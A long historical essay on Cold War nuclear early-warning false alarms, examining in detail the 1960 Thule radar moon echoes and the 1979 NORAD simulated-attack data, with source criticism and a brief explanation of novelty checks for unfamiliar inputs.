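# Nuclear false alarms of 1960, 1979, 1983 and 1995: how people recognised unfamiliar sensor conditions, and whether a machine could have

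## How missile warning works, and where an unfamiliar signal can enter

An early-warning system combines the sensors, computers, communication lines and command posts that a state uses to detect and report missile launches. The United States and the Soviet Union each built one during the Cold War so that their leaders would learn of a nuclear attack before the warheads landed. Podvig (2002) writes in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* that in that time, such a system has to provide the size of the attack, its origin and some basis for choosing a response.

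A false alarm is a report of a possible attack when there is none. In October 1960, a US radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon. In November 1979, simulated attack data appeared on live American displays. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight as rocket flames. In January 1995, a Russian radar tracked a research rocket from Norway that resembled a submarine-launched missile. Each time, people had only minutes to work out what they were looking at.

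### From a rocket's flame to a command post

The US system of about 1980 is the easiest to describe because two senators investigated it after a run of false alarms. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divides it into sensors, computers with their communication links, and command posts. A warning passes through them in that order.

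Infrared satellites usually give the earliest sign. They detect the heat of a burning rocket motor shortly after launch, and the system compares it with the heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar heat, so the detectors have to be sensitive enough to catch every missile without swamping the operators. Hart and Goldwater describe that balance as a continuing problem.

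Next, ground radars send out radio waves and track an object that reflects them, whether or not its motor is still burning. Coastal radars called Pave Paws would detect missiles from submarines within minutes of launch. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), a set of US-built radars in Greenland, Alaska and England, would detect intercontinental missiles several minutes later. Computers then use the track to estimate where the missile came from and where and when it will land.

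People at four command posts judged the result. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses warnings of attack on North America, was inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the Nebraska headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a reserve centre in Maryland. The satellites and Pave Paws sent their data straight to all four. Every other sensor reported only to NORAD, which processed the data and passed them on. A fault at NORAD could therefore put false missiles on screens in Nebraska and Washington, but officers there could compare them with the direct data from the satellites and Pave Paws.

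The work has been organised in much the same way since. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 US military instruction that divides warning into three tasks. Detection means picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means separating launches that threaten somebody from those that do not, and notification means telling the command centres. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but cannot reduce it to zero.

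### Fifteen minutes, or nearly thirty

An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target. Radar beams travel in nearly straight lines and the Earth curves, so a distant radar can't detect a missile until it climbs above the horizon. BMEWS could give a minimum of nearly 15 minutes of warning, along with a rough count of the warheads and their approximate time and area of impact, according to *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history commissioned by the US Defense Department.

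A satellite can detect the launch itself. Wainstein and colleagues estimate that this gives perhaps 27 minutes of warning. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, puts it at 25 to 30. The United States launched its first operational satellite of this kind only in 1971, so in 1960 no satellite could confirm or contradict the Greenland radar.

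Within half an hour, officers have to judge the data and reach the president, the president has to choose, and the order has to get to the forces before the warheads do. Robert Gates, then on the White House national security staff, later wrote that the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski allowed three to seven minutes for the president's decision. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast leaves far less time overall. In the early 1970s, the radars used to detect such missiles gave three to seven minutes of warning in total.

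Bombers added to the pressure, since an aircraft on a runway survives only if it takes off in time. In the early 1960s the Strategic Air Command kept half its force on 15-minute ground alert, which matched the warning time BMEWS gave. Commanders could send bombers up on a doubtful warning and call them back later, which nobody can do with a missile, so it was reasonable to start engines on weak evidence. But there is just as little time for the decisions that no one can reverse. Podvig's 2002 history concludes that with so little time, the procedures for assessing a warning have to be almost automatic, and there may be little or no time to recognise an error.

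### Two kinds of sensor and three levels of call

The main US safeguard against acting on one bad reading is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two physically different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites and radar. The satellites detect heat, and the radar detects solid objects that reflect radio waves. Few things except a rocket will produce both signals at the right place and time, so a natural effect that causes a false reading on one sensor should not trigger the other.

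Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), written by an Air Force officer, describes the working rule. No significant action followed a satellite's report until another source had verified it, unless a single source gave early and substantial evidence. A bad enough malfunction could meet that exception, because it can produce what looks like substantial evidence. Confirmation also takes time. On the figures above, BMEWS would confirm a satellite's report of an intercontinental missile about twelve minutes after the report came in, when the missile had fifteen minutes left to fly.

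Dual phenomenology is a strict form of cross-sensor check, which is any comparison of what independent sensors report about the same suspected event. A looser check helped keep a false alarm from escalating on 3 October 1979. At four that morning, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned Colonel William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo to Brzezinski from the same day, Odom (1979) recalls wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". The duty officer considered a call that would have brought in the Secretary of Defense, but held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater report that the radar had detected an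 old rocket body in low orbit, close to falling back to Earth.

Odom had joined a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. At the first level, the missile display conference, duty officers at the command posts looked at the data together until NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat. If he thought there might be one, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started the first steps to protect the forces. The third level, the missile attack conference, would include the president. Nobody had convened one by October 1980, when Hart and Goldwater reported.

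At the lowest level, officers held routine display conferences about harmless physical effects and changes to the sensors. There were 1,544 of these in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980, when they averaged about twelve a day. Over the same eighteen months, officers held 147 more display conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events led to a threat assessment conference: the falling rocket body, the simulated data of November 1979, a Soviet training launch whose predicted path looked unusual, and a failed computer chip. The crews dealt with odd signals every day, but presumably nearly all were of kinds they already knew.

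### The Soviet chain

The Soviet Union also had satellites and radars. The Oko satellite system, which entered service in 1982, monitored US missile fields for launches, and radars on Soviet territory scanned for incoming warheads. Planners wanted the radars as a second layer that worked on different physical principles, much like dual phenomenology.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces the route of a satellite warning in 1983. Computers processed the satellite data and raised the alarm at Serpukhov-15, a ground station southwest of Moscow, where the crew could also look at a picture from the sensors. The duty officer then reported whether he believed the alarm. His report went to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defense Forces, and finally to the General Staff, which had the authority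 to act. Some alarms seem to have travelled up the whole chain automatically, ahead of the officer's report, so he could advise that an alarm was false but could not necessarily stop it.

The General Staff would not have launched missiles at once either. Its duty officer would have contacted the political and military leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order. The normal procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. This gave people more opportunity to discover a mistake than the warning times alone suggest.

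Specialists disagree about how much the Soviet radars could help. *Russia's Antiquated Nuclear Warning System Jeopardizes Us All* (Washington Monthly, 2022) reports Podvig's view that radar warning comes too late to be a useful check on the satellites, but objects that radar provided that check in 1983. Both may be right. A radar on Soviet soil can show that no warheads are coming, but only late in their supposed flight. That is soon enough for leaders who intend to wait, but of little use to those who intend to fire before impact.

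### Where something unfamiliar gets in

An unfamiliar signal can enter either chain at the sensor and its surroundings, in the data path, or through the observed object itself.

At the sensor, the equipment can work as built and still receive something its designers did not allow for, such as sunlight at an unusual angle. The moon echoes of 1960 fit this category, even though the moon is itself an object, because it is a permanent part of the sky that the radar scans. The sunlight of 1983 also entered at the sensor, although the software that misread it contributed to the false alarm.

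The data path is the computers and lines between the sensor and the screen. The simulated attack of 1979 entered the system there. A fault of this kind can fill a display with missiles while the sensors detect nothing.

The 1995 alarm differed from the earlier ones because the unfamiliar thing was the observed object, a real, correctly tracked rocket of a type that the radar crew had not seen from that site. A "sensor condition" is the state of the sensor, its surroundings and its data path that shapes what operators see. As far as anyone knows, it was normal in 1995.

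Where an unfamiliar signal enters the system largely determines which safeguard can work. A second kind of sensor will usually show that glare or a stray echo is not a missile. It will also expose false data if the comparison uses a feed that bypasses the fault. It helps much less with a research rocket, which burns and reflects radio waves as a missile does.

### Familiar data and novelty checks

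People and computer programs learn to recognise a missile launch from examples. Familiar data are these examples and any inputs that resemble them. For the US satellites, the familiar data were the recorded heat signatures of earlier Soviet missiles. An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the familiar data. A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, will still give an answer for such an input, but that answer is unreliable.

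A machine for sorting British coins might be built by recording the diameter and weight of thousands of them. It would count a foreign coin as whichever British coin was nearest in diameter and weight, perhaps a ten-pence piece, because it would have no category for "none of these". A novelty check is an automatic test that scores how much an input differs from the familiar data and raises a flag if the score is above a threshold. With this check, the sorter would reject any coin whose diameter and weight were too far from all those on record.

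Somebody has to choose a threshold strict enough to reject foreign coins but loose enough to accept good coins that are worn. A foreign coin with exactly the diameter and weight of a ten-pence piece will pass at any setting, since the machine measures nothing else. A flag does not prove that a coin is bad, because a newly issued British coin would also be flagged. In missile warning, a real nuclear attack would be like the new coin, because nobody has a recorded example of one.

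### An uneven record

Historians know the American alarms mostly from documents and the Soviet and Russian ones mostly from recollection. Odom wrote his memo within hours. Senators Hart and Goldwater reported about four months after the June 1980 alarms that prompted their inquiry. The study by Wainstein and colleagues came out in 1992 through a freedom of information request, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) added papers from the Carter presidential library. Some gaps remain. The senators also wrote a classified version of their report, and the details of another false alert, on 28 May 1980, were still secret in 2012.

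Podvig calls the documentary evidence on Soviet accidents "virtually nonexistent". The available information comes from semi-official histories, memoirs and interviews. His account of the 1983 alarm rests partly on an interview that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, gave in 2006. Podvig is still fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. That seems fair, but we can be less sure what one officer saw and thought at a given minute. The evidence on the 1995 event has the same weakness, even though the Soviet Union no longer existed, and what happened in Moscow after the radar detected the rocket is still disputed.

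The American record also lacks detail in places. Wainstein and colleagues had access to official military histories, but they give the moon echoes of 1960 a single paragraph.

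## Radar echoes from the moon: Thule, 5 October 1960

The BMEWS station at Thule, on the north-west coast of Greenland, had been in service for less than a week when it reported a missile attack. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a study for the US Air Force's Air Defense Command, gives the fullest official account. On 5 October 1960, the rising moon set off alarm level five, the highest at the time, at NORAD's operations centre in Colorado Springs. The computer predicted no points of impact, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues write that the Strategic Air Command did the same, and that a later investigation traced the signals to the moon.

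On this account, the officers decided there was no attack before they knew what the radar had detected, because something that belonged in a real warning was missing. Neither history records who made the decision or how many minutes it took.

### A station without its tracking radar

In its November 1957 requirements, the Air Force asked for a network that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. The Defense Department then capped spending on the first two stations and the display centre at $822.7 million, and Ray lists the cuts that followed. The search radars lost one of their three planned beams. Thule would open without its tracking radars, which were supposed to follow single objects, help predict where they would land and reduce false alarms. The Air Force approved one tracking radar for the site in August 1960, but builders did not finish it until July 1961.

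That left four FPS-50 search radars. Each had a fixed reflector 165 feet high and 400 feet wide, and together they covered an arc of 160 degrees over northern Europe and north central Asia. Each radar swept its beams from side to side every few seconds at two fixed angles, 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, forming two sheets of radio waves called fans. A climbing missile passes through the lower fan and then the upper one. According to ARMSNET's *AN/FPS-50*, an entry in an online database of military equipment, the lower fan gave the first warning and the upper one made it possible to calculate the launch and target points.

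No second BMEWS station was working yet, so with no satellite to consult either, any check had to come from inside the Thule data.

The station was also far from finished. About 700 employees of RCA, the main contractor, ran and maintained it, and they still had to finish calibrating and testing it. Ray dates its initial service to 1 October. NORAD's historical summary for the first half of 1961 puts it a day earlier, and adds that fully automatic operation began only on 31 January 1961. When the Alaskan station reached the same early stage in June 1961, operators read the warnings off a computer and passed them on by voice or teletype, and somebody in Colorado entered them into the display by hand. Thule probably worked in much the same way in October 1960, since Ray writes that its data links to Colorado were not complete until December. If so, the many retellings in which officers watch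 a map fill up with missiles automatically are wrong.

### How the moon can look as near as a missile

A radar measures distance by sending out a pulse and timing the echo. The FPS-50 sent pulses continually, and its equipment matched each echo with the latest pulse. That works as long as every echo returns before the next pulse leaves. An echo from much farther away arrives after several more pulses have gone out, so the clock shows only the time since the last of them and the object appears far too close. Radar engineers call this range folding. If T is the time between pulses and c is the speed of light, then:

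apparent range = true range modulo cT/2

"Modulo" means the remainder after subtracting cT/2 as many times as possible. The 2 is there because the pulse travels out and back.

ARMSNET lists the FPS-50's pulse rate as 27 a second, with each pulse lasting two thousandths of a second. ARMSNET is a weak source, and it lists three antennas for the radar where Thule had four, but two checks support the pulse rate. First, it makes cT/2 about 5,550 kilometres, a little more than the radar's range of 2,500 nautical miles (4,630 kilometres) given by Ray, so an echo from a missile within range would return before the next pulse. Second, 10-megawatt pulses of that length and rate average 540 kilowatts. Ray reports exactly those peak and average powers for the BMEWS tracking radar, which used the same frequency band.

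The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, an early-1960s profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had managed the building of BMEWS. In that time the radar sent about 70 more pulses. The moon's true distance, about 390,000 kilometres, is 70 intervals of 5,550 kilometres plus roughly 1,100 kilometres, which is how far from Greenland the moon would have appeared on these figures.

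That last number is only an illustration, because small changes in the delay can shift it a long way. Delays of 2.58 and 2.62 seconds both round to 2.6, but they give apparent ranges of about 3,700 and 4,100 kilometres. A one per cent error in the pulse rate would also shift the result by thousands of kilometres. Popular accounts give an apparent range of 3,500 kilometres, which is possible, but these figures can't confirm it. They do show that the echo had to appear within 5,550 kilometres, where the radar was looking for missiles.

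Range folding makes a distant object look near without making it look fast. The Earth's rotation carries Thule towards the rising moon at no more than about 0.1 kilometres a second, while an intercontinental missile travels at around 7. In his memoir *BMEWS*, McManus (1996), a former Thule technician, says that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings (changes in an echo's frequency that reveal an object's speed) did not fit the computer's model of a threat, but that the number of echoes overwhelmed the system anyway. He probably heard this from colleagues, because he worked on the tracking radar, which did not exist in October 1960, but his point about speed is physically sound.

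Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that nobody had considered the problem of the moon while designing the system. The moon was already known to reflect radio signals, since the US Navy had spent much of the 1950s bouncing messages off it. The designers seem to have overlooked what this meant for a radar as powerful as theirs.

### Two fans, twenty minutes and no target

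Ray reports that the moon entered the lower fan first and the upper fan after "a lapse of 20 minutes". A missile would have been much quicker. At a distance of 3,000 kilometres, the fans are about 185 kilometres apart in height, so a missile gaining 3 kilometres of height a second, an illustrative figure, would take about a minute to get from one to the other.

This probably explains why the computer predicted no impact points. With only one crossing, it could not project a path to a target. In a real attack, second crossings would have followed within a minute or so, and the computer would have started predicting impact points. An officer who knew this could have become suspicious very early, simply because neither had happened.

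The twenty-minute delay was too long to be of much use. BMEWS might give as little as 15 minutes of warning, so the first warheads of a real attack could already have landed by the time the moon reached the upper fan. Ray attributes NORAD's judgement to the missing impact predictions and mentions the delay only afterwards.

Twenty minutes is also too short for the moon to have climbed from one radar fan to the other. Ray places Thule 927 miles from the North Pole, at a latitude of about 76.6 degrees. The sky turns by 15 degrees an hour, but near the pole most of that motion is sideways, and an object climbs each hour by at most 15 degrees times the cosine of the latitude. At Thule that is about 3.5 degrees, and slightly less for the moon because it drifts eastwards among the stars. The fans were 3.5 degrees apart, so the moon should have needed at least an hour, and in twenty minutes it could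 have climbed little more than one degree.

The thickness of the fans shortens the expected gap a little. ARMSNET gives the beam height as one degree, and the moon is half a degree across. After its lower edge left the bottom fan, the moon had to climb only two degrees before its upper edge touched the top one, but that still takes about 35 minutes. A twenty-minute gap would require each fan to detect the moon's edge nearly a degree from the centre of the beam, almost twice the nominal limit. An unusually strong echo might make that possible. But Ray seems to count from the first report in the lower fan, in which case the thickness makes no difference if the two fans are alike. For the gap to be twenty minutes, the lower fan would then have to have raised its alarm late, when the moon was already leaving it.

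The twenty-minute figure may originally have meant something else. Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland*, a page on a Danish peace group's website, quotes a 1973 book by Marc Ian Barasch in which it took twenty minutes for anyone to work out that the echoes came from the moon. Barasch is not reliable on details. He calls the Greenland radar White Alice, which was the name of a communications network in Alaska. But the same number appears with another meaning in a quite different account, so it may be a real duration that somebody attached to the wrong event.

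Wainstein and colleagues' account makes this slightly more likely, because it mentions echoes in only one of the Thule fans. If only one fan picked up echoes, there was no second crossing to time. But Ray's sequence is what a rising moon would produce, and the two histories may describe different stages of the same evening. The case for a false alarm doesn't depend on the exact interval, since an hour between the fans is even less like a missile than twenty minutes.

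### How the story grew

The best-known version, as told in Commonplace Facts' *Sputnik Sets the Stage for a Nuclear Attack False Alarm* (2025), is more dramatic. The radar goes live on 5 October and within minutes reports nearly a thousand missiles from Siberia. NORAD's commander is on an aeroplane, so the decision falls to his Canadian deputy, Air Marshal Roy Slemon. The reported range does not match the Soviet launch sites, the computer cannot predict any impacts, and American intelligence believes that the Soviet Union has only four operational intercontinental missiles. Slemon asks where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, is, learns that he is at the United Nations in New York, and calls off the alert.

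Some of this is plainly wrong. The station had entered service several days earlier, for example. Other parts are harder to judge.

The reported number of missiles varies widely between accounts, and the official histories give no number. *4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a Washington Star article, mentions a false signal of a single missile. Time's *Actuals*, a review of a television re-creation broadcast while Kennedy was president, describes more than a hundred unknown objects. McManus writes of thousands of warnings. The large numbers may be honest miscounts, made by treating each echo as a separate object. At Thule the moon would take about 25 minutes to pass through a fan one degree thick. A radar that swept across it every three seconds, say, would collect some 500 sets of echoes in that time, which could be reported as hundreds of missiles.

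The claim that the system was 99.9 per cent certain of an attack is more doubtful. Wright repeats it without a source, and it does not appear in either official history or in any of the three press articles from the 1960s. Ray's list of what the display in Colorado was built to show includes launch and impact areas, the minutes until the next impact and the alarm level, but no percentage of certainty. Someone explaining "alarm level five, the highest" to outsiders could easily have turned it into "99.9 per cent", but that is a guess.

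Khrushchev was in New York that day, and asking about him would have been sensible. Ray, Wainstein and colleagues, and the three press articles all omit the exchange. Commonplace Facts presumably took the officers' names and the dialogue from an earlier, fuller account that it does not identify, so the story may well be true, but it's much harder to say how much the exchange mattered. Both official histories, the review of the television programme and the popular version all report that the impact points were missing, and no other cue has that much support. The review adds that the computers showed no point of origin either.

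Accounts also disagree about how frightened people were, as Wright acknowledges. Time's profile of Holmes describes a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers waiting on the runways. Barasch writes that aircraft took off and crews fuelled missiles. McManus says that the doors of Cheyenne Mountain stayed locked for several hours, but in 1960 NORAD still worked at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs. The reports of bombers may come from a different alarm in late 1961, Fryklund's main subject, when the lines to BMEWS and Colorado went dead and the Strategic Air Command sent its alert bombers to the runways. Fryklund writes only that the command "responded quickly" to the moon echoes and stopped well short of war.

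None of this flatly contradicts the official histories, which record the outcome but not the mood. A command can prepare its bombers for a few minutes and still treat an alarm as false. The histories also have a weakness. Ray wrote about four years after the event, and his footnotes lead back to the Air Defense Command's own half-yearly histories and RCA's final report on the system. Both organisations had reason to describe the evening as calm. The histories are still the better guide to what the computer did and did not predict, because they were written from the records, with less incentive to tell a good story.

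According to Time, a telephone call got Holmes out of bed at home in New Jersey, and when he heard the signals described he realised that they were echoes from the moon. No official history mentions him in this role, but it is plausible, since he knew the equipment as well as anyone. The late hour is odd, because the echoes should have begun in the early evening by New Jersey time. The moon had been full the evening before, so it rose at around sunset, and Thule lies slightly east of Boston. Either Time added the detail about the bed, or the call came hours after the echoes began. If the call was late, NORAD had probably long since decided that there was no attack, and needed Holmes only to explain the echoes.

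Finding the explanation was still urgent, because the moon would rise again the next day. Engineers later built a filter to keep its echoes out of the computer, which took a few weeks, according to Wright. Until then, the crews knew what to expect at moonrise.

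## Simulated attack data on live displays: NORAD, 9 November 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at four American command posts showed a mass Soviet missile attack, although the satellites and radars were working normally and detected no missiles. Simulated data from a test scenario, used to try out the computers, had got into the live warning system. In the 1960 alarm, by contrast, the Greenland radar had detected something real.

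The fullest early account is a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which survives with two cover notes as *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). The White House had it by 21 November. Brown clearly wanted to reassure the president, but he admitted several mistakes, and other documents support most of his account.

### How the test data got out

NORAD was replacing its computers at the time. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the new 427M system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. It was about five years late. GAO's timetable has NORAD finishing the software conversion 26 months before testing was then due to end in November 1981, which would be about September 1979. If so, the alarm came about two months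 into a long period when NORAD was still testing computers it already relied on for live warnings.

When Senator Gary Hart later visited NORAD, he asked why officers had allowed development tests on the 427M computer. According to the National Security Archive, they answered that they had recommended a separate, isolated computer for testing, but the request had failed for "lack of funds". Brown mentions a "test computer", so NORAD apparently had a second machine, but it could be connected to the main system. NORAD got a properly separate test facility only after the alarm.

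According to the National Security Archive, software that simulated a Soviet attack was testing the 427M computers when its output "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The more popular story is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, blames a technician. That story dates from Pentagon press briefings in November 1979, and the Archive calls it a distortion.

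A test tape may well have been involved. The State Department told the NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of one. Loading a test tape for a test would not have been a mistake in itself, but NORAD never established what mistake or malfunction let the simulated data reach the live displays.

A review board spent four months investigating the cause, much as an accident board investigates an air crash. Hartinger (1980), the general who commanded NORAD, reported its findings to the Air Force chief of staff in March. The suspected device was a Message Generator Recorder, which, judging by its name, produced and stored warning messages. After a final test on 14 February, the investigators still could not make it fail in the same way. Hartinger left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

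A year later, GAO was more definite and attributed the alarm to faulty operating procedures. But it drew heavily on NORAD's own documents and cites no new test that reproduced the failure, so Hartinger's uncertainty seems better justified.

### A picture made to look like an attack

The moon echoes of 1960 were recognisable as false because the computer predicted no points of impact. The false data of 1979 probably had no such gap. People write a test scenario to find out how the system copes with a mass attack, so the numbers, timing and targets should fit together. Wright describes a display of an all-out strike against command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, the attack that American officers had trained for. In June 1980, by contrast, a failed chip produced counts that fluctuated and differed between command posts.

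The picture also appeared in several places at once. 427M automatically sent NORAD's warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, so an officer in Nebraska who rang the Pentagon would have heard that the missiles were on the screens there too. This agreement was very weak evidence, because every screen was showing a copy of the same NORAD data, but Wright points out that it made a local fault seem unlikely.

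Brown mentions more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in the simulated attack. The National Security Archive gives a figure of 1,400 missiles, which the title of one of its document collections describes as intercontinental. These accounts don't necessarily conflict, because the scenario could easily have contained both types.

Brown concedes that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false. Inconsistencies began to emerge there after about a minute. Officers at the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computers. This allowed them to notice, in less than 60 seconds, things that in Brown's judgement could not have been present in a real mass attack.

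Two of these inconsistencies are on record. The infrared satellites and the radars were working, but the satellites had produced no displays to match the launches and the radars had detected none of the submarine missiles. Brown also mentions "other anomalies" without listing them, so something else may have made officers suspicious.

The size of the simulated attack made the comparison much easier. A satellite might conceivably miss one missile, or a radar might be pointed the wrong way, but neither would explain why hundreds of missiles left no trace on any sensor. A simulated attack with a single submarine missile would have been harder to dismiss in a minute.

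It also helped that the Soviet Union was not testing missiles at the time. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studied these alarms, argued that the outcome could have been more dangerous if it had been. Such a coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, four missiles that a Soviet crew launched for training led to a threat assessment conference on their own. Four real launches would still not have matched a display of more than 200 submarine missiles, but an officer who sees fewer launches than expected has a harder decision than one who sees none, because he has to consider whether the sensors are missing the rest.

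The political situation may also have helped officers doubt the warning. Wright thinks relations with Moscow were calm enough to make them sceptical from the start. The National Security Archive describes relations as already strained that year, before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December made them much worse. Both are probably right, in that relations were poor but nobody had a particular reason to expect an attack that day.

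### Six minutes or eight

The deputy director for operations at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference. Brown writes that the conference conclusively judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm. *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* to NATO also reports that every command identified the data as false in less than six minutes. Both figures probably come from the same Pentagon inquiry, so the telegram adds little independent support.

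The Air Force Historical Foundation's page *November 9, 1979* gives a longer time. According to its short entry, the test data flowed for three minutes, and eight minutes passed between their appearance and NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The entry dates the film *WarGames* to 1980, three years too early, but the eight minutes could still be correct. The people on the conference call may have agreed that the attack was false before NORAD issued its formal assessment, or the two counts may start from different moments.

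Radars gave so little warning of submarine-launched missiles that some of those on the display could have been due to land before an eight-minute verdict, and perhaps before a six-minute one. The early doubts were therefore more useful than the final judgement. NORAD's officers told Hart that almost from the outset they had seen a "very high probability" that the warning was false. They had a motive to say so, because Hart wanted to know why nobody had informed the president. Even so, their claim fits Brown's timeline if "almost from the outset" means after the first minute.

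If the attack data did stop after three minutes, it stopped before anyone had finished judging whether the attack was real. That would have been strange in a real attack, but Brown doesn't mention it among the clues.

Another National Security Archive page gives a more alarming account of the eight minutes. According to its summary, NORAD concluded eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared that an "Attack Was Underway". The same wording also appears in a reading list in conference slides by Travaglini. Taken literally, this wording would mean NORAD came to believe in the attack two minutes after everybody else had rejected it.

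The word "no" has almost certainly dropped out. The Air Force entry has the same eight minutes and nearly the same phrase, but it reads "no strategic attack". Also, if NORAD had decided that a mass attack was under way, a missile attack conference should have followed, but Brown writes that officials considered one unnecessary.

### What took off

NORAD alerted its interceptor force and immediately launched ten fighters, according to the National Security Archive. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which the president could direct a nuclear war, took off from Andrews Air Force Base near Washington without the president or the defense secretary.

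Fighters defend against bombers, which might have followed the missiles, and the airborne command post takes off so that it will survive an attack. Neither could have stopped a missile, and both, like bombers, can turn back. Brown still treated their launch as a problem, and told Carter that officials were reviewing the procedures behind it.

The State Department told the allies in a telegram that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, had carried no nuclear weapons and had turned back within a few minutes. Sagan found there had been no earlier alert. The department had a reason to play down the launches, because NATO was about to decide on new nuclear missiles in Europe and Washington expected Moscow to use the alarm to raise doubts about American control.

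Accounts also differ on whether the nuclear forces reacted. Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their aircraft. Brown flatly denies any such measures, and the telegram supports his account. Brown is more believable because he was writing a top-secret memorandum to the president, who could easily have checked. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, so later writers may have mistakenly placed that detail in November 1979.

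### The three o'clock phone call

The same thing probably happened to the most famous story about the alarm, which Robert Gates tells in his memoirs as he heard it from Brzezinski. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's assistant Odom woke him to report about 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom rang back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski let his wife sleep because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. One minute before he meant to call Carter, Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

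Gates blames exercise tapes, so he evidently meant November 1979. The National Security Archive's 2012 essay and a 2019 UPI anniversary article both give that date for the calls.

But the hour fits June 1980 better. Hart and Goldwater time the start of the 3 June alarm at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington. A White House memo from that week, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), also places the conference call in the early morning. Odom listened to the call and described it as "eerie", according to the National Security Archive. Brown gives no time of day for the November alarm. The first press report, which survives in summary as NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), gives the time only as "yesterday morning". That could mean three o'clock, but it would be an odd way to describe the middle of the night.

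Odom's figures are also more consistent with June 1980, when a failed chip randomly replaced zeros in the missile counts with 2s. His second figure, 2,200, contains only 2s and zeros. The first, 250, fits less well, although somebody could have remembered 220 as 250. Gates also writes that Brzezinski told Odom to make sure that the Strategic Air Command was launching its bombers. Its crews were at least starting their engines in June, while Brown reports no such activity in November.

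None of this proves that the calls took place in June, and only a log or note from that night could. The confusion is understandable, however, because there were three alarms within eight months and Gates did not publish the story until 1996. Odom had also taken the four o'clock call about the falling rocket body in October 1979.

The date of the call to Brzezinski affects how close we judge the November alarm to have come to the president. Reporters heard at the time that the alarm had not seemed urgent enough to notify top officials. The National Security Archive considers this misleading because of the call. If the call to Brzezinski came in June, what the reporters heard may have been true, and the November alarm may have reached only the officers on the conference call while it lasted.

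### Vindication and complacency

Secretary of State Vance (1979) reported to Carter that the Soviet ambassador had delivered a message from Brezhnev on 13 November. Brezhnev had read that neither the president nor the defense secretary knew of the alarm at the time, and he complained that the world could come to the brink without their knowledge. He wrote that such errors had to be excluded "not 99 but all 100 per cent".

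In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom advised Brzezinski that Brezhnev's message was the start of a propaganda campaign and deserved a sharp answer. The reply sent to Moscow in December called the message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

In his cover note, Brzezinski summarised Brown's view as that events had "vindicated" the system. Brown himself was a little more cautious. He told Carter that the alarm caused him "real concern" and that the system still had faults. But he found the overall result reassuring, because the separate data paths had exposed the error and the people involved had used good judgement and overridden the computer.

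Marshal Shulman, Vance's adviser on Soviet affairs, wrote in a State Department memorandum (1979) of 16 November that false alerts of this kind were not rare and that "complacency" about handling them disturbed him. He asked whether Washington would not be concerned to learn that a similar Soviet alarm had sent a dozen aircraft into the air. He also noted that the procedures did not include telling the Secretary of State about an all-out attack.

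The two men disagreed less about the facts than this suggests. In his own draft of a reply to Brezhnev, Shulman wrote that the alarm had shown the American safeguards to be reliable. That was diplomatic language, but it is close to what Brown believed. Shulman objected to how often these alarms happened and how readily officials moved on from them. He had a point, since this was the second threat assessment conference in five weeks. But the State Department historians' *Preface* to a volume of Carter-era documents states that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 increased the administration's worries about its command systems, so the White House, at least, doesn't seem to have been complacent for long.

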